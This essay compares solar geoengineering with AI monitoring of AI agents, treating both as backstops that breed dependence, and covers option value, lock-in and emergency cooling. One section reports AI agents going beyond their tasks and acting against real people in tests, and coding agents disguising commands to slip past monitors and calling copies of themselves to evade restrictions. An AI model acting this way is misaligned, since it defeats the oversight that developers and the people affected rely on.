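# Solar geoengineering and AI oversight of AI: when an emergency safeguard creates a new dependence

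## Two safeguards that have to be kept running

Solar geoengineering is the deliberate cooling of the Earth by reflecting some sunlight back to space. It is also called solar radiation management or solar radiation modification (SRM). AI oversight of AI means using one AI system to monitor, audit, grade or investigate another. Climate researchers study solar geoengineering as a safeguard in case countries cut emissions too late. AI companies rely on AI overseers because their systems now produce far more work than people could read.

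Solar geoengineering and AI oversight of AI each limit a harm without removing its source, so somebody has to keep each one running for as long as that source remains. The two technologies have almost nothing else in common.

### Carbon that stays, particles that fall

The Earth's temperature is stable when the energy arriving as sunlight equals the energy leaving as infrared radiation, the invisible heat that all warm objects give off. Clouds, particles, gases and the ground reflect about 30% of the sunlight before it can warm anything. Greenhouse gases, mainly water vapour and carbon dioxide, combine with clouds to trap so much infrared that the amount reaching space is only about 60% of what the surface emits. When carbon dioxide is added, less energy leaves than arrives, and the planet warms until its hotter surface emits enough infrared to restore the balance. Climate scientists call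 the initial imbalance radiative forcing. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, puts the forcing from carbon dioxide added by people since pre-industrial times at about 2.3 watts per square metre in its policy briefing *Solar radiation modification* (2025). The decade from 2015 to 2024 was about 1.24 °C warmer than pre-industrial times, and the UN Environment Programme expects warming to peak at roughly 3.1 °C this century under current policies.

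Reflecting more sunlight would also close the gap. Each square metre of the planet receives about 340 watts of sunlight on average, so reflecting a further 0.7% or so would cancel those 2.3 watts. Stratospheric aerosol injection, the most studied form of solar geoengineering, would do this with aerosols, tiny particles suspended in air. Most modelling assumes sulfur dioxide, a gas that turns into reflective sulfate particles within about a month. The gas would have to be released in the stratosphere, the layer of air that begins about 8 km up at high latitudes and 20 km up in the tropics. Particles there last a year or two, long enough for winds to carry them across a hemisphere, whereas clouds and rain wash them out of the lower air within days or weeks.

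"Lifetime" here means the time in which a quantity falls to about 37% of its starting value. If particles have a lifetime of one year, less than 5% of a batch is left after three. Carbon dioxide does not follow such a simple curve, because land and ocean absorb it through several processes that run at very different speeds. The Royal Society reports that about 40% of any given release leaves the air within 20 years and a further 20% within a century. After 1,000 years, a fifth is still there. Offsetting a single year's emissions would therefore require fresh particles every year for centuries, in slowly shrinking amounts, unless the carbon was taken back out of the air and stored (carbon removal).

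The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo, in the Philippines, was a natural test of solar geoengineering. It threw a large quantity of sulfur dioxide into the stratosphere, forming sulfate particles that spread over both hemispheres and cooled the surface by around 0.3 °C at the peak. The cooling faded after a few years because nothing renewed the particles. The summary version of the Royal Society's *Solar radiation modification* estimates that holding the planet about 1 °C cooler would require injecting roughly one Pinatubo's worth of sulfur dioxide every year.

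Repeating Pinatubo every year would cool the planet three times as much as the original eruption did, because the ocean takes a long time to warm or cool. In climate models, about half of the full temperature response to a lasting change arrives within ten years, and a volcano's particles are gone well before then. Pinatubo confirms that the mechanism works, but a layer that people maintained for decades would produce a different pattern of effects from a single pulse, so the eruption is limited as evidence. Recent estimates of the injection needed for a given cooling still differ by more than a factor of two.

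Solar geoengineering can only mask warming, because it leaves the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Seawater would keep getting more acidic as it absorbed the gas. Average rainfall would fall more than if emission cuts had produced the same cooling, and the climate might get worse in some regions, though models cannot yet show which. People already offset about a quarter of the warming from greenhouse gases by accident, through particles from burning fuel and vegetation. A deliberate programme would differ in its size and in the commitment to keep it running, because a sudden halt would quickly bring back the masked warming, which climate researchers call termination shock.

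### Where solar geoengineering stands in late 2026

Nobody has deployed solar geoengineering on a scale that could cool the climate, and there is no agreement on who would decide to do so. *Who decides?* (2026), from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), starts from that lack of agreement. ARIA's £56.8 million research programme on climate cooling funds work on governance as well as science. The physical barrier is lower than the political one. In *Planetary Power*, a collection for the Carnegie Endowment, Lazard (2026) reports that a planetary-scale programme of stratospheric injection could start to lower temperatures within months.

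Funding for solar geoengineering is growing fast from a low base. SRM360's *Who Funds Work on Solar Geoengineering?* (2026), an analysis by a website devoted to the subject, counts $267 million through 2025, of which $214 million came in the last five years, and another $154 million in commitments from 2026 onwards. One for-profit company, the US-Israeli firm Stardust Solutions, has raised $75 million, or 28% of all known funding to date. Opponents of the technology report the same trend. Sanborn and Sapinski's *Who Funds and Who Pays* (2026), a study for the Heinrich Böll Foundation, found that funding grew more than tenfold between 2020 and 2025. The field is still very small. It received about $44 million a year over 2021–2025, while investment in clean energy passed $2 trillion in 2025 alone.

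Researchers have begun to set out what they would need to know before anyone could make a responsible decision. Reflective's *SAI Research Roadmap*, from a non-profit that promotes such research, divides the work into four phases with a gate between them:

- a review of existing evidence (two to three years);
- small outdoor experiments on how the particles form and grow (four to eight years);
- tests of whether they spread around the globe as models predict (four to eleven years);
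- cooling itself, under close observation.

The three phases before any cooling would take 10 to 22 years if run one after another, and would cost $370 million to $1.4 billion.

Others want the work to stop. Hundreds of researchers have signed the Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement, a campaign against what it calls "planetary techno-fixes" that also asks governments to end public funding for research in the field. From 2024 to 2026, many US state legislatures considered bills to prohibit or strictly regulate outdoor experiments and deployment (American Academy of Arts and Sciences, *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer*, 2026). The UN Environment Assembly has considered two resolutions on the subject and adopted neither. The University of Amsterdam's *Precaution means non-use* (2026) argues that existing international law weighs against using the technology.

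That case appeared in the week after COP31, the UN climate conference in Antalya, ended without agreement on its main decision. The draft under discussion did not mention fossil fuels. Failures like this drive interest in solar geoengineering. In October 2026, more than 250 people met in Reykjavik for a three-day summit on deliberate intervention in the climate. Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) describes a field emerging into public view but still deeply divided over money, governance and deployment. It also notes that the United Nations now accepts that the world will miss its goal of limiting warming to 1.5 °C.

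### Why AI agents need checking

An AI model is a computer program that has learned its behaviour from examples rather than from rules written for each situation. Its makers run a training process that adjusts billions of internal numbers until the model's output fits a large body of text and other data, then train it further on particular tasks. A chatbot built on such a model answers a message and waits for the next one. In an AI agent, software gives the model a task and a set of tools. The model proposes a step, such as running a command or opening a web page, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the agent finishes or somebody stops it. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes agents that browse the internet, write and run code, work with other agents and help to develop AI itself.

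Alignment is the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. It is hard partly because training shapes behaviour without producing a list of rules that anyone can inspect. Developers cannot yet guarantee that their systems will always behave as intended, and UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) states that alignment "is not solved". The institute had seen this in one of its own tests of hacking ability, in which it gave agents internet access so that they would have the tools of a real attacker. In a small number of runs, the agents went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute then paused its riskiest tests, tightened control over internet access and began to monitor tests as they ran.

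A developer also has reasons to monitor AI agents doing everyday office work. *How we monitor internal coding agents*, by an OpenAI researcher, reports that the company's own coding agents had disguised commands in a way that got around monitors, tried to upload files to the public internet and called other copies of themselves to get past restrictions. OpenAI had not found deliberate sabotage in real use, and the agents seemed, on the whole, too eager to finish the job. But an overeager agent with access to a company's code can still do damage.

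People could not do this checking themselves because there is too much of it. IT Brief Australia, a trade publication, reported that OpenAI's system had monitored tens of millions of coding sessions in five months. At the low end, 20 million, that is more than 130,000 sessions a day. If a person needed five minutes for each, the company would need about 1,400 reviewers working eight hours a day, weekends included. Five minutes is a low estimate, since one session may hold hours of an agent's work.

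So developers have another model do the reading. At the time of the researcher's post, OpenAI was monitoring 99.9% of its internal coding traffic with its most powerful models and sending the more serious cases to people within 30 minutes. AI companies, outside evaluators and governments all use AI monitors, according to *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) also describes it as common for a language model to review an agent's actions, its written reasoning or both.

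### Backstops, and what they leave in place

A backstop is a safeguard that people prepare or put in place in case the preferred way of preventing harm fails. For climate change, the preferred way is to stop adding greenhouse gases to the air. For AI, it is alignment, because a system that could be trusted to do what its developers intended would need little oversight.

Some safeguards end an emergency, as a sprinkler does when it puts out a fire. Others, like a pump in a leaking boat, can be safely stopped only when somebody has fixed the underlying problem. Solar geoengineering is the second kind. Zarakas, Chay and colleagues (2026), in *Data to evaluate the regional impacts of stratospheric aerosol injection*, say that injection would have to continue for as long as carbon dioxide concentrations stayed high. They add that the mere availability of the technique could become an excuse to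 put off cutting emissions.

AI oversight also has to be kept running, though the parallel is looser. An overseer that blocks a harmful command prevents that harm but doesn't change the model that proposed it, or any other copy of that model, so the developer has to check the next session as well. The developer can retrain or retire the model, so physics doesn't fix how long the fault will last. But the replacement is usually a more capable model whose alignment is also unproven, so it needs checking too.

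Suppose the backstop works. With a layer of particles in place, emissions might continue and the amount of masked warming grow, making it more dangerous each year to stop. With an AI overseer in place, agents might take on more work while the people who could once have checked it moved to other jobs. Both safeguards could end in lock-in, a state in which people keep to an earlier choice because the alternatives have become too hard to adopt or too scarce. Such a safeguard might therefore replace one irreversible danger with another, but it need not. Depending on a safeguard can still be better than suffering the disaster it prevents, and the Royal Society allows that policymakers may one day judge solar geoengineering the less bad of two bad options.

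That judgement still lies ahead for solar geoengineering, and governments can decline to begin. Evidence about dependence on it has to come from climate models, volcanoes and reasoning about how states behave. AI developers already use AI overseers daily, and they introduced them without anything like the decade or more of staged tests that Reflective proposes for particles. UK AISI says many monitoring techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood. Researchers can study dependence on AI overseers in actual use, but that dependence may be forming while they collect the evidence.

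## What makes a safeguard hard to reverse

The danger of depending on a safeguard is largely determined by how hard it would be to give up. The worst case is usually called "irreversible", but that word has several meanings. Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, notes that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs only one way. The word is more useful when it means either losing flexibility when the future is uncertain or losing something so distinctive that nothing could replace it. Safeguards require a further distinction between stopping the activity and undoing its effects, because people may be able to do one but not the other.

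### Four ways of being stuck

Suppose a family fells a 300-year-old oak to make room for a garage. They can tear down the garage and plant an acorn, but neither they nor their grandchildren will see a tree like the old one. Nobody can restore the earlier state, even though the felling took only an afternoon and doesn't oblige the family to fell another tree.

A measure can be impossible to stop without having lasting effects. Nobody can stop a firework rocket once its fuse has burned down, but a minute later it is over, and the garden may look just as it did before.

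Some safeguards are easy to remove, but removing them would do great harm because the problem they hold back is still there. When a builder takes out a load-bearing wall, a steel prop can hold up the ceiling. Anyone could remove the prop in a minute, but the weight overhead would bring the ceiling down. The safe way to remove it is to fit a permanent beam first.

People can become stuck with a measure because its alternatives are no longer available, even if stopping it would cause no collapse. When most households in a village buy cars, the bus company loses its passengers and closes the route. Any household can still sell its car without hurting anyone, but then it has no way to get to work. Nobody chose this outcome, and no household can restore the bus route on its own.

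Several of these conditions can hold at once. If the prop stays for ten years, and the only local firm that fits beams closes in the meantime, removing the prop is dangerous and its replacement is hard to find. If the ceiling then falls on a painting, nobody can restore the painting either.

The oak is the only strictly irreversible case, because nothing could bring back what was there. In most cases, irreversibility is a matter of degree. The forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* splits that degree into how far an action's effects would fade once people stopped sustaining them and how far people could undo those effects by trying. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (Shu and Wei, 2026) defines irreversible decisions as those with a large expected cost of reversal, whether physical, strategic, legal, financial or political.

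Exit cost is a narrower idea. It is the harm, money and time that safely ending the use of a safeguard would involve. For the prop, it is the price of the beam and the work of fitting it. The two measures can give opposite results. Stratospheric particles look easily reversible because they fade quickly, but that same quick fading would make a sudden halt harmful.

### What a way out is worth

Economists have put a value on keeping a choice open. The starting point is *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974); Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) sets out the model in its simplest form. An owner can preserve or develop a piece of land in each of two periods. Development is permanent, so building in the first period settles the second as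 well. The owner doesn't yet know what the land will be worth in either use but will find out when the second period begins.

The owner could fix a plan for both periods now, using average values. Or the owner could leave the land alone, learn the truth and then choose. Option value is the difference between the two:

option value = (average result of choosing after learning) − (result of the best choice made before learning)

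The ability to act on later information never has negative value, because someone who learns the truth can always ignore it and follow the original plan. This holds even for people who aren't averse to risk. But they benefit only if they learn something while they are still free to act on it. An owner deciding whether to build gains nothing by waiting if they will know no more next year, and they can't use new information once they have built.

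A small example shows how the loss from leaving reduces the value of being able to leave. Suppose a choice brings a gain of 1 at once, and later either a gain of 4 or a loss of 6, with equal odds. Its expected value is 1 + ½ × 4 − ½ × 6 = 0, so on average it brings no gain. Now suppose that in the bad case the chooser can leave, losing *c* instead of 6. The expected value becomes 1 + ½ × 4 − ½ × *c*, or 3 − *c*/2. The choice was worth 0 without the exit, so this is also the value of the exit. It falls to zero when *c* reaches 6, because the chooser then loses as much by leaving as by staying.

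| Exit cost *c* | Value of the exit | What the chooser does in the bad case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | Leaves, and loses nothing |
| 2 | 2 | Leaves, and loses 2 |
| 4 | 1 | Leaves, and loses 4 |
| 6 | 0 | Loses 6 either way |
| 10 | 0 | Stays, and loses 6 |

The person deciding whether to stop has the same legal right to do so in every row. A treaty clause or company policy that lets people stop a safeguard at any time therefore offers little protection by itself. It is useful only while stopping does less harm than continuing.

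Abel, Dixit and colleagues (1995), in *Options, the Value of Capital, and Investment*, derive the general form of this result for a firm buying equipment. A firm that can resell a machine, even at a loss, has a put option, the right to sell at a given price. When the resale price falls by one unit, the option on the last machine bought loses value equal to the probability that the firm will want to sell. In the example that probability is ½, so each extra unit of exit cost lowers the option's value by ½. Greater uncertainty makes the option more valuable. If the later result were 6 or −8 instead of 4 or −6, the average would be the same, but the exit would be worth (8 − *c*)/2.

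Their steel plant example shows why estimating exit cost in good times is misleading. The owner will want to sell when the steel market is depressed, and other steelmakers will then pay far less than the plant would cost to replace. Office furniture doesn't have this problem, because firms in other industries can use it. When the event that makes people want to leave also makes leaving more expensive, an average exit cost underestimates what they will face.

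We can also use the example to compare starting now with waiting. Somebody who waits gives up the immediate gain of 1, learns which case is true, and takes part only if the result is good. If the opportunity is still there, waiting is worth ½ × 4 = 2. Starting now, with the option to exit at a loss of *c*, is worth 3 − *c*/2, so it is better than waiting only if *c* is less than 2.

That threshold assumes that the opportunity will still exist later and that people can learn the truth without starting. Emergencies tend to upset both assumptions. If the opportunity has only an even chance of lasting, waiting is worth 1 and starting is better up to an exit cost of 4. If people can learn the truth only by starting, waiting is worth nothing, so starting is better at any exit cost below 6.

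Waiting can also be irreversible. In the land model, leaving the land alone keeps both uses possible. But the OECD, in a chapter on option value, points out that people can permanently lose environmental benefits by not acting, just as they can put money into a policy and be unable to recover it, as with a fishing fleet that has no other use. Similarly, early adoption of a safeguard against permanent damage may close off ways of managing without it, while waiting may allow that damage to happen. Option value therefore gives no general rule for or against a backstop.

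### How a choice hardens

The exit cost *c*, treated as fixed so far, often starts low in practice and rises as people make other decisions that depend on the original choice. Economists study this as path dependence. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, calls a sequence of economic changes path-dependent when events far in the past, including chance ones, can have an important influence on its outcome.

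David's example is the QWERTY keyboard. The inventor Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys of his typewriter by trial and error, because the metal bars that carried the letters jammed when keys were struck in quick succession. The arms maker Remington took over manufacture in 1873 and nearly went bankrupt with it. At the start of the 1880s, the United States probably had not many more than 5,000 of these typewriters. Rivals soon sold typewriters with no bars to jam, some with a more sensible layout. Yet between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of those rival machines began to offer the QWERTY layout too.

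When touch typing arrived in the late 1880s, teachers taught it on Remington's QWERTY layout. From then on, a typewriter was useful only if an office could find typists who knew its layout. Each new QWERTY typist made QWERTY machines a better purchase, and each machine sold gave learners more reason to choose QWERTY. Retraining typists was expensive, while changing the keys was getting cheaper, so manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists. David attributes this outcome to technical interrelatedness, economies of scale and nearly irreversible investments.

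Economists disagree about how much the world lost as a result. David cites US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which the rival Dvorak layout repaid the cost of retraining within ten days. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis showed that the evidence behind such claims was dubious, and cited studies that put Dvorak's advantage at 2 to 6% at most. The economic historian Puffert, in the survey *Path Dependence*, accepts much of this but observes that they never answered David's point about typing lessons. The keyboard is weak evidence that lock-in leads to bad results, but better evidence of how lock-in happens.

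*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) describes the general form of this mechanism, which economists call increasing returns. The more people adopt something, the more the next person gains by adopting it. If cars arrived all at once on an island where drivers could use either side of the road, drivers would at first be divided. Once one side got far enough ahead by luck, everyone would have a strong reason to join it. Small rewards for individual drivers to switch would then have no effect, because anyone who switched alone would face oncoming traffic. This kind of lock-in need not be permanent. Sweden moved its traffic from the left to the right in 1967 by making everyone switch on the same morning.

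A later version of Arthur's model, which Puffert reproduces, shows how sensible choices at every step can lead to a poor result. The first user gets a benefit of 10 from technique A or 4 from technique B. Every ten earlier users of a technique raise its benefit by 1 for A and 3 for B. With 30 earlier users each, the two would be equal, and with 90, B would yield 31 and A only 19. But B never reaches 30 users, because each newcomer compares a well-used A with an untried B that yields only 4.

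A technical choice can remain hard to change even after the original equipment wears out. If the only obstacle to change is an old machine that still works, the obstacle disappears when the machine wears out. Railways are different because wheels have to fit the track. None of the early nineteenth-century equipment is still running, but each railway replaced it piece by piece with parts that fit the same track width. According to Puffert, more than half of the world's railway routes now use a gauge that began with horse-drawn coal carts.

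Shu and Wei apply the same reasoning to AI. In their model, organisations send tasks to whichever person or system offers the best combination of quality, cost and fit with existing work. They assume that this fit improves with use, so tasks increasingly go to whichever person or system is already ahead. They offer no measurements of how strong this effect is.

### Early control, late knowledge

When exit cost rises over time, discovering a problem helps only if it happens before the exit cost gets too high. Dixit and Pindyck (1997), in *Expandability, Reversibility, and Optimal Capacity Choice*, study firms whose cost of disinvesting varies with time or with the capacity already installed. In the small example, let the exit cost start at 1 and rise by 1 a year. Someone who discovers the problem after one year can avoid a loss of 6 at an exit cost of 2. After five years the exit cost is also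 6, so leaving no longer helps.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave this problem its best-known form in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can change its course fairly easily, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, so much else has grown up around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Puffert reports a similar argument made by Paul David in 1987, that lock-in can happen before anyone knows how beneficial each path would be.

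In Collingridge's dilemma, people may or may not learn a technology's effects before it becomes hard to abandon. They can learn sooner, for instance by trying the technology on a small scale. They can also slow the growth of their dependence by keeping the alternatives in working order, which usually means maintaining things that seem unnecessary at the time. Collingridge advised favouring decisions that are easy to correct if they prove wrong.

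### The objection from the water supply

Dependence alone does not seem to be enough reason to refuse a technology. A city that has filled in its wells could not manage a month without piped water, and cities depend just as heavily on electricity and sewers. Refusing every technology that creates dependence would have meant refusing most of the technologies that made modern life bearable.

Liebowitz and Margolis argue that people who can foresee a bad outcome have reason to avoid it, and that a firm that owns the better technique can sell it below cost until enough users have joined. If an inferior arrangement survives anyway, the cost of changing it may exceed the gain, in which case keeping it is the best choice available. Puffert replies that the interesting cases involve poor foresight, which is normal for new and unproven techniques.

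The objection is correct that dependence alone is no argument against a safeguard, but it doesn't address how much harm stopping would do, how fast that harm would grow, or who would suffer it. A city adds water pipes over decades, learns from other cities, and can bring in tankers when a main bursts. A safeguard would be a worse choice if the harm from stopping it grew faster than people's understanding of that harm, even if it handled the emergency equally well.

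The people who run a safeguard may not be the ones it harms, so they may make the wrong choice about whether to keep it. Suppose keeping the safeguard would do 6 units of harm in total and ending it would do 4. If the operator would bear all the harm of ending it but only half the harm of keeping it, the operator compares 4 with 3 and keeps it. Now suppose ending it would do 10 units of harm, of which the operator would bear only 1. An operator who would bear all 6 units from keeping it will end it, and other people will bear the remaining 9.

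For any particular safeguard, then, three things need finding out.

- **What happens on stopping?** The prop is dangerous to remove because of the weight above it, so the answer depends on how much harm the safeguard is holding back and how fast that harm would return.
- **How long does the need last?** A prop that stands for a week while the beam is on order is hardly a dependence. One that has to stand for a century needs a century of people willing and able to look after it.
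- **What alternatives survive?** A village that has kept its bus can give up its cars gradually. If the route has closed, somebody has to find drivers and buses first, and the villagers need their cars until then.

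## Whether solar geoengineering can reverse damage in an emergency

One way to limit dependence on solar geoengineering would be to hold it in reserve. Countries would cut emissions, keep the means of injection ready and use them only if the climate took a dangerous turn. This emergency argument has three premises:

1. People can recognise a dangerous threshold in time to act.
2. Cooling works quickly once they act.
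3. Quick cooling undoes the damage.

If all three are true, waiting does little harm, and the dependence begins only when the alternative is worse. There is good evidence that the Earth's surface would cool quickly, but much weaker evidence that anyone could recognise the threshold or that the cooling would undo the damage.

### The case for an escape route

The best-known defence of solar geoengineering is *Albedo Enhancement by Stratospheric Sulfur Injections* (2006) by Paul Crutzen, an atmospheric chemist who had shared a Nobel Prize for work on ozone. Crutzen argued that particle pollution was causing more than 500,000 early deaths a year, but its sulfate also reflected sunlight, so cleaning the air would add to warming. A few per cent as much sulfur would give similar cooling if it were placed in the stratosphere, where particles last far longer.

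Crutzen called stratospheric sulfur injections an "escape route", for use if the world warmed by more than 2 °C or faster than 0.2 °C per decade. Cooling would begin within about half a year. People could stop the injections at short notice if side effects appeared, but they could not stop the warming that the injections had been hiding as quickly. He still thought cutting emissions was by far the better solution, but saw little reason to expect it. According to SRM360, the idea was on the fringes of climate research until his essay appeared.

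In *Climate Engineering Responses to Climate Emergencies*, Blackstock, Battisti and colleagues (2009) defined a climate emergency as severe consequences of climate change that arrive too fast for even immediate emission cuts to avert much of the harm. Emission cuts and carbon removal both take decades to lower carbon dioxide concentrations, so only reflecting sunlight could help within a few years. If Greenland's ice began to decay fast enough to threaten coasts in a few decades, there would be some time for tests, but persistent droughts or storms already doing great harm would call for a faster response.

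Blackstock and colleagues did not recommend deployment, and they identified a weakness in the emergency argument. If the Ross Ice Shelf broke off and the West Antarctic ice behind it began to slide into the ocean, even immediate cooling might not stop it. They therefore raised the possibility of "pre-emptive" cooling, before the threshold was crossed, but thought nobody could yet choose it with confidence.

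The speed of cooling also depends on preparation. Crutzen's half-year figure is for technology that is already in place. Brody, Visioni and colleagues (2024), in *Kicking the Can Down the Road*, point out that injection would need new aircraft and that no existing institution could decide on deployment and oversee it. Reflective's research phases would also have to come first. A quick response to an emergency in the 2050s would therefore require work that began long before anyone could foresee it.

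### Recognising a threshold

The emergencies that people fear most involve tipping points. *The interaction of solar radiation modification with Earth system tipping elements* (Futerman, Adhikari et al., 2025) describes a tipping point as a critical level at which a small further push leads to a self-sustaining change. In Greenland, for instance, melting lowers the ice surface into warmer air, which melts it further. Past some point, this could continue even if the climate stopped warming.

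Another candidate is the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC), a system of currents that carries warm, salty water north, where it cools, sinks and returns south at depth. The current estimate is that a collapse would begin at 4 °C of global warming, with an uncertainty range of 1.4 to 8 °C. *Failure to track a stable AMOC state under rapid climate change* (van Westen, Börner and Dijkstra, 2026) argues that a fixed temperature may be the wrong kind of threshold. When carbon dioxide rose very slowly in a climate model, by 0.5 parts per million a year, the circulation stayed stable up to 5.5 °C of warming. With faster increases, it collapsed at about 2 °C. A government that waited for a particular temperature could therefore act too late, or act when no collapse was coming.

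Scientists can look for warning signs of an abrupt change, such as a shift in how the system fluctuates. But Sillmann, Lenton and colleagues (2015), in *Climate emergencies do not justify engineering the climate*, explain that these signs do not show when the change will happen and appear only if the climate changes more slowly than the system responds. Ice sheets, ocean currents and large forests respond so slowly that today's warming may be too fast for the signs to appear. By the time people noticed the change, the old state might no longer be stable. Monsoons can shift quickly enough to look like an emergency, but they are regional, and global cooling might disturb rainfall further.

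The uncertainty also creates a legal problem. International law allows a state to plead necessity when it faces "grave and imminent peril". *‘In case of emergency press here’* (Markusson, Ginn and colleagues, 2014) found that plea hard to make for solar geoengineering, because scientists have only a limited ability to predict abrupt climate change.

Horton (2015), in *The Emergency Framing of Solar Geoengineering*, reviewed about ten plausible tipping points and found none that experts then considered at once likely, highly damaging and abrupt. The loss of Arctic summer sea ice came closest, but the damage looked manageable. Part of that judgement is now out of date. Futerman and colleagues cite more recent estimates that put the threshold for Greenland's ice sheet between 0.8 and 3 °C of warming and West Antarctica's between 1 and 3 °C. Today's warming is already within both ranges. Yet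 even at 3 to 5 °C, Greenland's ice would take several thousand years to disappear almost completely, so its loss may never become an emergency in any particular year.

Somebody would have to declare the emergency. Sillmann and colleagues observe that evidence already suggested in 2015 that West Antarctica's ice had passed a tipping point, yet no government had declared an emergency. Politicians might also declare one for their own reasons. Horton cites India's emergency of 1975–77, when the government used "internal disturbance" to justify suspending civil and political rights. He accepts that institutions can restrain such powers, and that a dangerous tipping point nobody has yet identified might still call for rapid cooling. The argument for emergency use is weak in general but could hold in a particular case.

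### Cooling in 2020 and cooling in 2080

*Flawed Emergency Intervention* (Pflüger, Wieners and colleagues, 2024) tested what cooling could repair if people recognised the danger late. The study used CESM2, a computer model that simulates the atmosphere, ocean, land and sea ice together, to run three simulations to 2100 with very high greenhouse gas emissions. The first had no intervention. In the second, aerosol injection began in 2020 and held warming at 1.5 °C. In the third, warming continued until 2080, when abrupt injection brought it back to 1.5 °C. In the simulations with injection, a control program compared the global temperature with the target each year and adjusted the amount of aerosol.

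Both interventions met the temperature target. AGU's *Emergency atmospheric geoengineering wouldn’t save the oceans* (2024), a summary from the study's publisher, reports that after the late start, the surface and the top 100 metres of the ocean cooled to 1.5 °C in about ten years. The temperature fell below the target for a time, which Pflüger and colleagues attribute to the control program.

At the end of the century, the deep ocean was as warm after late cooling as with no cooling. This heat raises sea level because water expands as it warms. Early cooling limited the build-up of heat but did not stop it, because the deep water was still catching up with warming from before 2020 and kept absorbing heat from the surface.

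In the simulation without injection, the AMOC's strength and the heat it carried north both fell by roughly half. Early cooling greatly reduced this decline. Late cooling stopped the circulation from weakening further but did not restore it, and its effect on the northward flow of heat was unclear.

The sharpest difference was in deep convection, the winter mixing of dense surface water to great depths in the North Atlantic. Without injection, convection stopped west of Greenland's southern tip around 2050 and east of it around 2060. Early cooling prevented the eastern shutdown and delayed the western one by about a decade, with occasional active years afterwards. Late cooling brought back a single year of convection in the east and none in the west.

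Salt is probably the reason. Surface water sinks only if it is dense enough, and both cold and salt make it denser. In every simulation, more fresh water reached the surface of the North Atlantic and diluted it. This weakened convection and the AMOC, which then carried less salt from the south, so the surface became even less salty. Early cooling roughly halved the loss of salt. By 2080 most of that loss had happened, and cooling from then on did little to restore the salt.

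Cooling could not make up for the lost density, because seawater gains less density from each degree of cooling as it gets colder. Cooling ordinary seawater from 10 °C to 5 °C adds about 0.7 kg to each cubic metre, but cooling it from 5 °C to 0 °C adds only about 0.4 kg. Losing one gram of salt per kilogram of water removes about 0.8 kg per cubic metre, so the second 5 °C of cooling would recover only about half of that loss.

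Pflüger and colleagues stress that these are extreme cases, chosen to make the effects easy to see. Nobody would sensibly combine unchecked emissions with a sudden start in 2080. The late simulation covers only 20 years of cooling, so the ocean might recover later, and a few years of convection could bring enough salt north to help restart it. The result also comes from one model, and convection may be more stable in others. Still, if abrupt cooling cannot easily repair these changes, a slower start at the same late date probably couldn't either.

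### The same temperature, a different ocean

A short delay seems to do much less harm. Brody and colleagues compared starts in 2035 and 2045 under moderate emissions, using a related version of the same model. They estimated the 2035 case by interpolating between simulations with slightly different temperature targets. In the last simulated decade, starting in 2045 required about 20% more sulfur dioxide each year to maintain the same temperature, to offset heat the Earth absorbed during the delay. Surface climate differed little between the two cases, and the difference in the AMOC was not statistically significant. Waiting might help the ozone layer, because the chlorine that destroys ozone through reactions on the particles' surfaces is slowly disappearing.

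Brody and colleagues warn that their model may represent tipping points poorly. Their study also differs from Pflüger and colleagues' in emissions and injection pattern as well as length of delay. Together, the studies suggest that a delay of ten years may be tolerable and one of sixty too long, but they can't show where between the two lasting harm begins.

Even with no delay, a temperature target does not determine the state of the ocean. Lee, Tilmes and Bednarz (2026), in *Exploring divergent long-term stratospheric aerosol injection scenarios*, ran 150-year simulations in which carbon dioxide rose by 1% a year. Two of them had the same targets for the global average temperature and for the temperature contrasts between the hemispheres and between the equator and the poles. Injecting mostly at 15° south slowed the AMOC's decline, while injecting mostly at 30° north and south stopped the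 decline. Most simulations of injection last 80 years or less and could miss such slow changes.

Aerosol injection can lower the global temperature within years, but cooling does not automatically restore the North Atlantic's salt content, the thickness of the ice or species that have died out. Some parts of the climate system also show hysteresis, meaning that they return to their old condition only if temperatures fall well below the level at which the change began. For example, an ice sheet that started to collapse at 2 °C of warming might not regrow at 1.9 °C.

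### What cooling could prevent, and what it could repair

Futerman and colleagues assessed 15 parts of the Earth system that might tip or change in a self-reinforcing way. They judged that solar geoengineering would probably weaken the causes of change, at least partly, for nine of them. They were less hopeful that it could reverse a change already under way.

| Change | Would cooling weaken its causes beforehand? | Could cooling reverse it once under way? |
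|---|---|---|
| Loss of summer sea ice | Partly to almost fully | Probably, with enough local cooling |
| Loss of mountain glaciers | Partly to almost fully | Probably in part |
| Dieback of northern forests | Partly | Probably, over a century or so |
| AMOC collapse | Partly to more than fully | Uncertain, possibly in part |
| Abrupt permafrost thaw | Almost fully | Probably not |
| Greenland ice sheet collapse | Partly to almost fully | Probably not for many decades or centuries |
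| Antarctic ice sheet collapse | Unknown | Probably not |

None of the 15 had strong evidence, and for eight the evidence was weak or very weak. Some entries also don't show that studies disagree. Two of the modelling studies that Futerman and colleagues review found that fast enough cooling could reverse a collapse of Greenland's ice, while another found that the ice would not regrow quickly.

Late cooling would work best on sea ice, which depends closely on local temperature and little on past warmth. Permafrost, ground that stays frozen for years, releases carbon dioxide and methane when it thaws, and cooling the ground again does not bring that carbon back. West Antarctica's ice melts mainly from below, where it touches an ocean that takes decades to centuries to respond to cooling. One study in the review found that cooling would have to begin by mid-century to prevent or delay the ice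 sheet's collapse under medium emissions, and that it could not prevent the collapse under very high emissions.

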